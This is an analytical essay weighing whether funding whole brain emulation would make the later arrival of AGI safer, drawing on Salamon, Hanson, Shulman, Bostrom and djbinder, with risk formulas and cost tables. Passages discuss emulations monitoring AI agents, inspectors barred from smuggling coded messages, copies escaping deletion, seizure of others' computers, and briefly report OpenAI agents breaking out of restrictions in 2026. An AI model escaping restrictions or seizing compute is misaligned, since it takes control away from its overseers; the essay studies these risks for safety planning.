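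There is little reason to worry that brain research will speed up the leading AI systems of 2026. Their developers improve them with more computing power, more data and better training, and aren't waiting for advances in neuroscience. If this continues until AGI arrives, neither emulation nor neuromorphic AI will come first, and spending a few hundred million dollars on brain research will barely change the date.

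But emulation has a realistic chance of coming first only if trained models stall for decades, which is also when AI developers would be most eager for ideas from the brain. djbinder's 3 per cent is an average over all futures, including the majority in which emulation cannot come first. If neuroscience supplied 30 per cent of AI progress after such a stall, an invented but not absurd figure, $100 million would bring AGI forward by about eight days. A $10 billion emulation programme would bring it forward by about two years, if the effect grew in proportion to spending. Anyone who funds emulation because they expect language models to stall should use something like these figures instead of the one-day estimate.

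## What would follow if emulations came first

If trained models stalled for decades and emulation arrived first, people would still want AGI, and emulated researchers could design it faster than human ones. A world with emulations would either go on to build AGI or somehow stop the research for good, so Salamon calls emulation "not a stable state". The second transition is the later arrival of de novo AGI in such a world. Whether emulation is worth having first depends largely on how that transition would go.

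Salamon doesn't consider the present world stable either. She names four outcomes that would be stable: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. She thinks a period of emulation would probably make the better outcomes more likely.

Emulated minds might also change before AGI arrives. Salamon compares the brain to tangled computer code, which engineers can't improve one part at a time. But developers could try variations, as evolution does, and copy any that worked to every available computer. After a few years, the minds doing AGI research might have little in common with the people who volunteered for the first scans.

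### Two risks instead of one

Let b be the chance of disaster if AGI arrives first. If emulation arrives first, the world has to survive two changes. Let a be the chance that emulation itself leads to disaster, and b′ the chance that AGI does so later, if emulation has gone well. Emulation first is better only if

(1 − a)(1 − b′) > 1 − b

which is the same as b′ < (b − a)/(1 − a).

Suppose the risk of a bad outcome is 50 per cent from AGI if it comes first (b) and 10 per cent from emulation (a). Emulation coming first then improves the overall odds only if it reduces the later risk from AGI (b′) by more than a ninth, to below 0.4/0.9, or about 44 per cent. If AGI remained exactly as dangerous as before, the chance of a good outcome would be 45 per cent instead of 50.

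The table shows how low b′ would have to be for other values.

| Risk if AGI comes first (b) | Emulation risk (a) of 0.05 | Emulation risk of 0.1 | Emulation risk of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 0.05 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | Below 0.47 | Below 0.44 | Below 0.29 |
| 0.9 | Below 0.89 | Below 0.89 | Below 0.86 |

Someone who thinks AGI has a 90 per cent chance of ending badly can accept fairly dangerous emulation if it makes AGI slightly safer, while someone who puts AGI's risk at 10 per cent has almost nothing to gain from emulation and quite a lot to lose. This may help explain why so many people at the Singularity Institute, whose staff were unusually pessimistic about AGI, preferred emulation.

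The formula assumes that an AGI which arrives first and goes well will also make later emulation safe. Without that assumption, both orders involve two risks, and emulation first looks better than it does in the table. The formula also counts only disasters, although a world of copied workers could be unhappy without any disaster.

### Why the second transition might be safer

Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, gave three reasons to think that emulations would make AGI safer.

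One advantage of emulations is that people could apply what they already know about human psychology. Before scanning a contract lawyer, a project could check her disciplinary record and talk to former clients. It could also design institutions in which even a selfish emulation would do best by behaving well. In her talk, Salamon went further and imagined repeatedly restarting the same saved person, testing them each time, and then giving them a narrow role in which their behaviour was predictable. She compared this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know when a guard is watching, and accepted that moral objections might rule it out. Careful selection mainly reduces the risk from emulation itself, and makes AGI safer only if the people selected also control AGI research.

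Salamon also expected emulations to be good at monitoring AI systems less human than themselves, because they could run fast and in many copies. If an AI agent wrote 3,600 words a minute, keeping up would take 15 people reading 250 words a minute. Three emulations running at five times normal speed could also keep up, but at $40,000 an hour each they would cost $120,000 an hour, compared with $3,000 for 15 professionals at $200 an hour. At a thousand times normal speed, a single emulation could read the output of nearly 70 agents. So this advantage depends on emulations becoming much faster or much cheaper than today's hardware allows.

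Salamon's third reason is that fast emulations would have more time to think for each unit of computing power. If training a large model takes three months, a researcher running at five times normal speed waits 15 months of her own time, and one running at a thousand times waits 250 years. Such researchers would have good reason to work out a theory instead of training one huge model after another, and Salamon thought this would favour designs that their builders understood. But much of what developers know about making trained models safe also comes from experiments, so emulated safety researchers would have to wait too.

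In the talk, Salamon added that emulations could live indefinitely and might therefore plan further ahead. They would also have seen one radical technology arrive, which might make them take the next more seriously. But emulations who had benefited from one technological revolution might be just as eager for the next.

### How much time a lead would buy

Salamon illustrated the value of speed with the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If one group had the same lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times normal speed, they would have 4,000 years to work on safety before anyone caught up. On present-day chips, the practical limit is probably a speed-up of about five, which turns four years into 20. A six-month lead, closer to the gap between the top AI companies, would give them 500 years at the higher speed and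 two and a half at the lower.

Whether that is enough depends on d, the years of extra work needed to secure an AGI's goals, which was 25 in the earlier example. If the leader has a lead of L years and its emulations work at k times normal speed, it will have done k × L years of work by the time a careless rival has emulations. From then on both work at the same speed, so the leader can finish a goal-designed AGI before the rival finishes a careless one only if k × L is greater than d. A four-year lead at five times normal speed gives 20 years of work, which is five years too few. At a thousand times normal speed, a lead of about nine days would be enough.

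Running 100 emulated researchers for four years at $40,000 an hour each would cost about $140 billion and occupy two million H100-equivalents. They would do 2,000 person-years of work, which 500 living researchers could do in the same four years for under $1 billion, at $200 an hour each. The emulations would be worth the extra cost only if the problem needed a few people to think for a very long time and more staff could not speed it up.

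### Whether careless developers would gain as much

LessWrong contributors Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov argued about this in an online discussion of a report on the Singularity Institute's 2011 workshop. Dai thought that people had only a tiny chance of building a goal-designed AGI before emulation or some other way of increasing human intelligence. Nesov questioned what emulation would change, since he thought it would bring both goal-designed AGI and catastrophe closer, and would advance AGI of this kind more than catastrophe only in unlikely circumstances.

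Nesov agreed that a group that dominated emulation could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem. He thought that people would have at most 150 years without emulation, and more likely 50 to 80. But careless developers would have emulations too, he argued, and their research would speed up just as much. He thought careful researchers were no more likely to dominate emulation than to solve the problem before emulation arrived.

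Dai replied that a race to emulation would at least be fairer. Goal-designed AGI is much harder to build than careless AGI, so careful researchers racing directly to AGI would need far more people and computing power than their careless rivals. In a race to emulation they would not have that disadvantage, and might need to win only by a small margin. He added that a group that dominated emulation would have no strong reason to hurry on to AGI, since it would already have most of the benefits. "No strong reason but natural stupidity," Nesov answered. He wanted researchers to develop enough theory in advance to make a deliberate delay respectable.

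The lead a careful group would need depends on how fast the emulations run. At a thousand times normal speed, Dai is right that a narrow lead could be enough. At five times, the group would need a lead of more than five years to do 25 years of extra work, and Nesov's doubts look justified. Dai's point about having no reason to hurry also applies only to a group with a long lead, as the race model suggests.

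### Which technology is ready last

Emulation requires computers, scans and cell models, and which of these is ready last affects how suddenly the world changes. Hanson expects a broad, anticipated transition if computers are last, a narrow, anticipated one if scans are last, and a narrow, unexpected one if cell models are last.

If scanning and cell models were ready today, an hour of emulated thinking would cost about $8,000 at the fastest practical speed, 40 times a senior professional's fee. If the price of computing halved every two years, emulations would match that fee in about 11 years. Governments could spend those years learning from a small number of expensive copies.

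If cell models took another 20 years, while computing got cheaper at the same rate and the world's stock of chips grew to match, the stock would be about a thousand times larger when the first emulation ran. If the owners gave up every other use, it could run two million emulations, each costing about $8 per hour of thinking. Computing power that is already in place when the last missing piece of a technology arrives is called a hardware overhang.

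*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concluded that emulation would broadly be safer if it came sooner, partly because of the risk of an overhang. Slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Late emulation could also be gradual, because in Sandberg's model of arrival dates, emulation that arrives late is more likely to have been waiting for computing power, in which case there is no overhang. The danger is that scanning or neuroscience is delayed while computers keep improving, which creates an overhang.

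Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more scanned people would be ready to run once emulation became possible. A larger initial population should make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. They considered this prediction weaker, and it conflicts with their first. If scans are ready before cell models, computers probably will be too, and the transition will be sudden. Hanson recommends the opposite, speeding up work on cell models. Scanning 100 brains in advance would also be expensive, at $1 billion to $4 billion each, or $100 billion to $400 billion in total.

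At the moment the world seems to be heading for a sudden transition, since scanning and neuroscience are further from ready than computing.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought much would depend on computer security. If owners could control what ran on their machines, emulation would be comparatively safe. If processing time were easy to steal, an emulation or its creator could seize other people's computers and fill them with copies, and the technology could upset the balance of power between countries. Stealing processing time would be of limited use while each emulation needed thousands of closely linked chips, but would become more attractive as that number fell.

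Their view of openness also depends on security. They think publishing emulation technology would make it safer if computers can be made secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively expected computers to be secure enough and favoured open research. The unauthorised activity by AI agents that OpenAI reported in 2026 is some evidence against that expectation.

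### Hanson's economy of copies

*The Age of Em* describes what Hanson thinks would happen if emulations became cheap and governments did little to restrict copying. Suppose an emulated lawyer earns $100 an hour and her hardware costs $8 an hour. People can profit by running more copies of her until there are so many lawyers that the fee approaches $8. Hanson expects this to happen in nearly every occupation. Once developers have scanned about a thousand people and found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he predicts that almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

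Employers would copy only the best workers, so most wages would go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. "Spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it finishes, would do most of the work. Hanson expects them to see this as a part of their lives that they chose not to remember, rather than as death. They would be poor, with little to spare, but they would not go hungry or fall ill, and he believes most would find their lives worth living.

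Humans would lose their jobs. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Hanson predicts that most would live comfortably on investments in the new economy, outside emulation cities that would probably be toxic to them. People without investments would not have this income, so he advises everyone to acquire assets or insurance beforehand.

The economy would grow extremely fast because factories could produce workers as quickly as machines. Hanson estimates it would double every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years now. He bases this on how long factories take to produce goods equal to their own mass, and on how growth accelerated when people took up farming and then industry. Three past eras are not much evidence, and an emulation that costs thousands of dollars an hour to run would not produce anything like this growth.

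In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says the emulation era "may only last a year or two" and that he does not know what would follow. His blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint* says typical emulations might experience millennia in that time, because he expects them to run about a thousand times faster than people. If they ran at only five times human speed, two years would feel like ten.

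Hanson also estimated that de novo AGI would take about three centuries to develop at past rates, during which the present economy would double 20 times. If emulations arrived when that work was half done, ten doublings would remain. If the economy then doubled every month, AGI would arrive ten months after emulation. He thinks the economy would by then be so large that a single AI project would be very unlikely to take over the world.

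Those ten months would feel like more than 800 years to an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed, and about four years to one running at five times, but human governments would still experience only ten months. The estimate also assumes that AI has a long way to go when emulations arrive. If nine tenths of the work were already done, which seems more plausible after recent progress, only two doublings would remain and AGI could follow in two months.

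### Clans that act as one

Shulman's "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, would outcompete others largely because they could delete copies freely. A group could save an emulated lawyer's state regularly, find the moment when she worked best, and start a copy from that moment for each short task. The copy would be deleted when the task was done, and a fresh one would do the next. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that took less than an hour. The lawyer would have to care more about the group than about her own survival, because a copy that feared deletion would try to escape.

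Clans could improve themselves the same way, by teaching thousands or millions of copies with different methods, keeping the best and deleting the rest. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let such clans outbid everyone else for computers. A country could forbid these practices, but if economies doubled within weeks, another country that allowed them might soon be powerful enough to disarm it.

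None of this requires very strange people. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Soldiers already risk death for their countries. A project would need only a few productive volunteers with suitable beliefs, because market demand would then lead to many copies of them.

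Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He noted that members of a team usually share values more closely than members of a nation, and argued that keeping values the same gets harder as groups grow. Copies that adapt to different jobs become different people, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned. A clan that kept restarting from a single version would innovate less, and that version might be worse at every job than a specialist. He also thought that ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits. For example, a copy could be created under an agreement that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

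History supports Hanson's doubts about very large groups. But Shulman's argument depends on being able to restore an official to the state in which he was most loyal, which no past ruler could do. A clan could test one copy exhaustively, staff a police force with duplicates and replace each duplicate before its opinions changed. Shulman imagined one such officer for every other resident. These officers could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

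### Whether rivals would keep one another in check

The 2010 proposal to fund emulation depended on a large number of emulated people restraining one another. If no single mind could overpower the others, nobody would need to design a perfectly safe one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik allows that many systems of similar ability might maintain a balance of power for a while, but he thinks a single authority is more likely in the long run. A ruler who can reprogram his servants doesn't have to worry about rebellion as human kings do, so concentrated power tends to stay concentrated. Competing factions might also end their competition without conquest by forming a lasting agreement.

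War could upset the balance sooner. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 per cent of its own population in return. A 90 per cent chance of death would deter ordinary people, but a superorganism might regard the loss as no worse than its daily deletions, provided it could rebuild the hardware. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that if emulations lived in a few huge cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill nearly all of them, although emulations might find solutions to threats that people have failed to control.

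Even a peaceful balance of power would do little to make AGI safer, because rivals too evenly matched to conquer one another have a strong reason to build AGI first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a balance keeps the risk from emulation at 0.1 but leaves the risk from later AGI at 0.5. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. If one clan took control and banned careless AGI research, the risks might be 0.3 and 0.2. The chance of a good outcome would rise to 56 per cent, but the danger of tyranny would be much greater.

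Shulman suggested a way to keep the balance without the race. Rival clans could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, each including copies from every clan. The inspectors would run inside a program that all sides could examine, and could send only short public messages, so that none could smuggle out secrets in code. Each side would regularly return its inspectors to an earlier saved state, which would erase whatever they had learned about the other side's defences. If such teams worked, and kept the two risks at 0.15 and 0.25, the chance of a good outcome would be about 64 per cent. But the clans would have to agree on the treaty before any of them built AGI, and on Hanson's timetable they might have less than a year.

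## Whether and when to push emulation forward

Someone who thinks emulations would make the later arrival of AGI safer may still think it a mistake to fund emulation research. Funding is worthwhile only if it makes emulation more likely to come first and this benefit outweighs any harm the research does.

### What a push would have to achieve

Differential technological development, in this case, means shortening the wait for emulation by more than the wait for AGI. A push raises the chance that emulation comes first by some amount Δp. It also brings AGI forward by some time t, because AI developers can use part of the research. Let g be the improvement in the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first, and r the improvement from each extra year of preparation for AGI. The push helps only if

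Δp × g > t × r

djbinder's central estimate is that $100 million for emulation would bring AGI forward by 0.8 days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 10 percentage points and r is one percentage point a year. The lost time then costs about 0.0022 percentage points. To make up for it, the money has to raise emulation's chance of coming first by 0.022 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,500. If emulation research helps AI ten times as much per dollar as ordinary neuroscience does, the figure is about 1 in 450.

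$100 million would cover at most 1 per cent of the tens of billions that Schons expects a human emulation to cost. It is also unlikely to change whether emulation or AGI comes first if the two arrive decades apart, as most forecasters expect.

### The 2011 workshop

At a two-day workshop after its 2011 conference, the Singularity Institute asked whether humanity should speed up the technologies that emulation needs. Although the institute preferred emulation, the group's best guess was that humanity should not speed them up.

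The participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if de novo AGI came first, whether or not its builders had designed its goals. They also expected a push for emulation to produce neuromorphic AI first, with a reported probability of 85 per cent.

These two figures are enough to set up the comparison. Let w be the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first and n the chance if neuromorphic AI does. A push that gets one of the two brain-based technologies ahead of de novo AGI improves the odds only if

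0.85 × n + 0.15 × w > 0.14

If the push fails and de novo AGI still comes first, the chance is 14 per cent, the same as without the push, so the condition does not change.

The next table shows how high w has to be for different values of n. The last column replaces 85 per cent with 60 per cent, a figure from a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute. Asked what the first human-level machine intelligence would be like, 12 of 32 people expected something inspired by the brain, 12 something entirely artificial and eight something like an emulation. Of the 20 who expected a brain-based machine, 12, or 60 per cent, therefore chose brain-inspired AI. The sample is tiny, and the question did not mention a push for emulation, so the 60 per cent is only a rough check.

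| Chance of a good outcome if neuromorphic AI comes first | Needed from emulation (neuromorphic first: 85%) | Needed from emulation (neuromorphic first: 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 35% |
| 5% | 65% | 28% |
| 10% | 37% | 20% |
| 14% | 14% | 14% |

With the workshop's figure, a change of one percentage point in the prospects of neuromorphic AI matters as much as a change of almost six points in the prospects of emulation. The result therefore depends mostly on how dangerous neuromorphic AI would be. People who think it would be no worse than de novo AGI should favour the push even if emulation is only slightly better than either, while people who think it would nearly always be fatal should oppose the push unless emulation is almost perfectly safe.

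The participants treated timing as the tiebreaker, which suggests that the other considerations were roughly balanced. They thought pushing emulation forward would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner, and that this would lower the chance of a good outcome. If n is 8 per cent and w is 50 per cent, the push raises the chance of a good outcome from 14 to 14.3 per cent. But if each year of preparation adds one percentage point to that chance, bringing AGI forward by four months more than cancels the gain.

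The organisers admitted many shortcomings in how they had collected expert opinion. Some readers thought even 14 per cent was much too optimistic. Another didn't see why neuromorphic AI should come before emulation, since someone can know how neurons work without knowing how to put them together. The reply was that neurons, unlike transistors, have already evolved to produce intelligence, and that researchers will be able to simulate the simpler parts of the brain before the whole.

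The argument from timing applies to de novo AGI too. When a reader pointed this out, Muehlhauser agreed and said that *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) had already advised against speeding up AGI. The advice concerned each field as a whole and left room for work on selected parts. The same reader had largely stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because he thought it helped careless AGI developers as much as careful ones. He suspected that emulation offered more topics that would not help the wrong people, which fits Byrnes's later case for brain mapping. Another reader objected that if all careful researchers stopped working on the theory of goals, careless ones would win by default.

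### Bostrom and Shulman on timing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates the question of when AGI arrives from the question of whether emulation arrives first. A later arrival leaves more time to work out how to control a superintelligence. Faster emulation research may shorten that time, by helping neuromorphic AI or by producing emulations who then build AGI quickly.

But delay is also dangerous, because it prolongs exposure to what Bostrom calls state risks, such as an asteroid impact, which add up over time. A step risk, by contrast, comes from making a transition and doesn't grow if people wait. He regards the arrival of superintelligence mainly as a step risk, so preparation can reduce it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of preparation removes more danger than another year of exposure adds. If exposure adds 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, waiting is clearly right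 when preparation removes one point a year. It stops being worthwhile once the easy safety work is finished and preparation removes only 0.05 points.

He thought the case for promoting emulation was strongest for someone who doubts that people can solve the control problem for AI, worries little about neuromorphic AI or the second transition, and expects emulation and AGI to arrive at about the same time. Most forecasters now expect them to arrive decades apart, so few people meet all of these conditions.

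In the 2010 argument, Shulman and his colleagues preferred emulation to come first, but he thought it much less clear that speeding it up was the best use of money. He asked which investments people have to make far in advance. The theory needed to build a safe AI might be impossible to rush, whereas people might be able to set up institutions for managing emulations fairly quickly. If so, funders should spend money on AI safety now and leave emulation until it is closer.

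Some of the work on emulation is just as hard to rush, though. djbinder expects a billion-dollar investment to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because it takes years to hire and train people and build laboratories. Someone who wants the option of a large emulation project in 2040 has to train people well before then.

### The case revived at Foresight Institute

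Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports technologies too new for most funders, took up the question again in 2023. Its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a two-day meeting in Oxford, chaired by Sandberg and the institute's chief executive, Allison Duettmann. According to the invitation, many people now expected AGI sooner than before, and some of them wondered whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough for it to arrive first.

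Foresight Institute named three conditions for this strategy: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up significantly, and the speed-up must not create other risks or ethical problems. The first condition is awkward for the revival of interest in emulation, because news that AGI is near makes people want a safer alternative more urgently but also means there is less time to build one.

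A second workshop brought more than 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders to Berkeley in May 2024. They compared emulation with other ways brain science might make AI safer (Rao 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). "High-fidelity" emulation is the detailed copying that Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2008. "Low-fidelity" emulation trains a neural network on recordings of brain activity and behaviour until it imitates them. The participants also considered implants that connect brains to computers, and AI modelled on the mechanisms behind human empathy.

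| Approach | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity human emulation | $2–4 billion | About 10 years of research, about 5 to build |
| Low-fidelity mouse | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Low-fidelity human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain–computer implants | More than $1 billion | More than 5 years |
| AI with human-like empathy | $1 million | 3 years |

Rao calls these ballpark figures and says the participants did not all agree on them. The figures also conflict with others from the same meeting. A summary lists ten years in total for high-fidelity emulation, with no separate time for building it. The working group on low-fidelity emulation allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive human model, almost three times the seven in the table. The estimate of $2 billion to $4 billion is also far below Schons's estimate for a human emulation.

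Even the optimistic dates for emulation, 2034 to 2039 (ten to 15 years from May 2024), are probably too late to beat AGI. Metaculus forecasters give a 75 per cent chance that general AI will exist by late 2036. A low-fidelity human emulation in 2031 would come closer, but it might not be a copy of anyone. It would have learned what a person does in the situations that researchers recorded, and its developers could not be sure of its motives in other situations. The participants listed this among the risks, and the group working on high-fidelity emulation considered its own approach safer.

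Other speakers questioned the safety case. Maria Avramidou of Oxford accepted that a successful emulation would start with human values, but asked how those values would change once emulations could copy themselves and faced new incentives. Jan Kirchner of OpenAI warned that people might still be at risk from AI even if they were directly connected to it. Sandberg advised the field to treat its critics as an unpaid focus group and to define more clearly what would count as success.

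Foresight Institute has funded related research through its AI safety grants since 2023. One recipient is building models of rodent behaviour, another is developing a faster X-ray method for mapping brains, and a third is trying to simulate how a brain grows from a single cell. At the time of the 2024 report, the institute was also planning a $20 million programme of fast grants with a grand prize, and a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity mouse brain. By the workshop's estimates, one such mouse brain would cost about $20 million, as much as the whole grant programme and 20 times the prize. Juan Benet, who runs the technology company Protocol Labs, compared the effort required to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, which were several orders of magnitude larger than the proposed funding.

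The emphasis had changed by 2025, when Foresight Institute's invitation to that year's workshop described advanced neurotechnology as a possible "AI defense strategy" that might help people work with AI systems or compete with them. The institute also hoped for insights into how to build more human-like AGI. None of these benefits requires emulation to arrive first. The last one comes close to neuromorphic AI, which had made the 2011 group hesitate.

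### Whether digital people would make AI safer

Another advocate, writing for people interested in effective altruism, made the case in terms of "digital people", meaning emulations. He thought that speeding up their development could reduce the risk from AI, for four reasons:

- Developers could afford to have a digital person check an AI system's decisions much more often than a living one.
- Digital people could think faster and make copies of themselves, so AI would have less of an advantage over humanity.
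- Companies would have less reason to build AGI, because digital people could already do much of the work.
- Governments would already be used to policing computers, since digital criminals could break into them and digital victims could be trapped inside them.

The first and third reasons depend on emulations becoming far cheaper than they would be on today's hardware, and the second also requires them to be fast and numerous. The argument about policing is stronger, because even a few crimes involving emulated people might persuade governments to watch large computers more closely.

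The advocate accepted that brain research might improve AI, that people might build more chips to run emulations, and that a faster-growing economy would also speed up AI development. One critic thought these concessions were reason enough to reject the plan, because emulation was so unlikely to come first that funding it would mainly improve AI.

Another critic objected on moral grounds that a sadist with an emulation could create huge numbers of suffering copies, and would support any promising peaceful way to slow emulation down. The advocate replied that he was discussing when digital minds should arrive, not whether they should, and that the threat would lead people to police computing. Policing would answer the objection only if it started before the abuse. It might, because each copy would at first need tens of thousands of chips, and few criminals could obtain that many unnoticed.

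### What emulations could do after AGI

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder doubts that emulations would be useful if AGI came first, at least while people are developing superintelligence. The memo doesn't cover any longer-term role for them.

Cost is the main obstacle. The 20,000 chips that djbinder assigns to one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A current model can write a 2,000-word document for less than ten cents. If the emulated contract lawyer, running at normal speed, took three hours to write the same document, the work would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much.

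djbinder expects a large gap to remain even if engineers make emulations much more efficient. Evolution had to build brains out of slow chemistry, and much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful copy inherits these limits, while AI designers can ignore them.

Developers might reduce the cost by distillation, training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. djbinder thinks this could work for the next few seconds of behaviour but is much less sure about months or years. To learn how the lawyer's opinions change over a year, the network might need a record of her living through one. At five times normal speed and $40,000 an hour, that would take about ten weeks and cost about $70 million. It would also mean putting a person through a year of life to produce training data, which djbinder sees as a serious moral problem.

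An emulation might still be valuable because it is a particular person with human values. djbinder considers three uses that depend on this:

- **Copying trusted people to do critical work.** Besides the expense, developers would need great confidence that the copy was accurate, since small errors could leave it effectively drunk or insane.
- **Making an emulation more intelligent until it becomes a superintelligence with human values.** Minor changes in brain chemistry already alter personality, so a large increase in intelligence could do much more damage. Everyone else would also have to stop improving ordinary AI in the meantime.
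- **Studying an emulation to learn what human values are.** Language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without killing them.

The third objection is persuasive, because researchers could spend less and still learn nearly everything an emulation would teach them. The first is less persuasive. djbinder argues that AI may deserve more trust than an emulation, because developers can see more of a language model's internal workings and will have tested it far more thoroughly. But OpenAI's agents broke out of their restrictions several times in 2026 despite such testing. Governments that could afford an emulation might reasonably want one as well, because they understand its likely failures from long experience with people.

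### The value of arriving before a moratorium ends

djbinder concludes that emulations would matter mainly if governments recognised the danger of AGI and agreed to a worldwide moratorium on developing it further. An emulation project could then catch up, and emulated people could do useful safety work before development resumed. Money spent today helps in this scenario if it makes emulations ready before the moratorium collapses, when they would otherwise have come just too late.

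The memo's calculation starts with the time saved. djbinder guesses that everything the emulation field achieves before AGI would shorten the later project by half a month if AGI is three years away and by three months if it is 20 years away. The saving is small because a powerful AI could soon redo most of the earlier research. An extra $100 million would account for half of the field's spending in the three-year case but only 3 per cent in the 20-year case, so it would save between 0.1 and 0.3 months, and the calculation uses the higher figure.

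Suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing in each month, and emulations take T months to build. The chance that it survives for T months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. The chance that it then collapses within a short further period Δ is about hΔ. The value of arriving Δ months earlier is therefore about

V = hΔ × e^(−hT)

If h is very low, the moratorium will probably last long enough anyway. If h is very high, it will collapse long before emulations are ready. V is highest in between, at h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the project. Putting 1/T in place of h gives

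V = Δ/(eT)

With Δ at 0.3 months and T at 12 months, this is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent. djbinder reduces it to 0.3 per cent, because the moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most favourable length. By the same formula, 0.3 per cent corresponds to a moratorium that lasts, on average, either a little under four months or about seven years.

The remaining inputs are guesses. djbinder gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10 per cent chance that international politics permits a moratorium. If both hold, having emulations in time reduces the risk of catastrophe by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a reduction of ten percentage points. The whole sum is

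0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

A smaller grant would achieve more per dollar. djbinder expects $10 million to save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million, or 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. A $1 billion grant would save only half a month, or 0.05 basis points per billion dollars. On these figures, djbinder thinks $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would not.

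### How much depends on the guesses

The two 10 per cent guesses affect the result more than any other input. The table shows the result, in basis points per billion dollars, for different values of both, with a grant of $100 million and the other inputs held fixed.

| Chance that emulations are useful | Moratorium 1% likely | Moratorium 10% likely | Moratorium 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
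| 10% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The highest value is 2,500 times the lowest, and reasonable people could probably defend most of the values in the table. The calls in 2026 to control the pace of AI development might justify putting the chance of a moratorium above 10 per cent, although even Amodei opposed stopping altogether. A higher estimate of the chance that emulations are useful is harder to justify while they cost so much more than other ways of getting work done.

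djbinder's sum also omits a cost that the same memo estimates elsewhere, the 0.8 days by which $100 million would bring AGI forward. The memo describes this as essentially negligible, but the benefit is also tiny. If each year of preparation lowers the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days costs about 0.22 basis points, seven times the benefit of 0.03. The grant would do more harm than good unless a year of preparation were worth less than about 0.14 percentage points. This is the 2011 tiebreaker again, and it points the same way. If both 10 per cent guesses rise to 50 per cent, however, the benefit becomes 0.75 basis points, more than three times the cost.

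Another problem is that the assumed 12-month timeline for the project relies on help from a superintelligent AI. A moratorium worth having would probably stop development before superintelligence, so the project would have much less help and take longer. But research from before the moratorium would also keep more of its value, because no AI could quickly redo it.

Suppose the project would take ten years under these conditions, and spending $100 million beforehand would shorten it by one. At the most favourable length of moratorium, V is 12/(2.718 × 120), or about 3.7 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent in the memo's version, and the result is 3.7 basis points per billion dollars. The one-year saving is an invented figure, and probably a generous one for a project that may cost tens of billions. Still, the example suggests that early spending is most valuable if AI stays limited for a long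 time, either because governments stop it or because progress stalls.

The memo attracted little debate. One reader agreed that emulation is unlikely to help with the risk from AGI, called it "a bad investment of time or money", and said that almost nobody was reading the post.

### What funders can do now

Nobody has committed close to what a human emulation would cost. Basic neuroscience gets $0.5 billion a year, about 1 per cent of the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Many projects share that money. Flourish has raised the same amount in one round for brain-inspired AI.

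The field's next large expense could be a complete mouse connectome, which Asimov Press now estimates would cost about $100 million. djbinder warns that it would be useful for emulation only if it recorded the right molecules, and nobody yet knows which ones those are. That is another reason to start with smaller animals, as Zanichelli and colleagues propose.

For a funder concerned about the risk from AGI, the sums above favour small grants over large ones. Small grants could fund tests on flies and fish larvae, better preservation of tissue, and wiring diagrams, which give AI developers little they can use. They would also keep a few hundred trained people in the field. If governments agreed on a moratorium, or AI progress stopped for several years, those people could start a larger project without first spending years recruiting and training staff. Experiments on how the cortex learns,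 which would also help AI developers, could reasonably wait until AI development had stopped.
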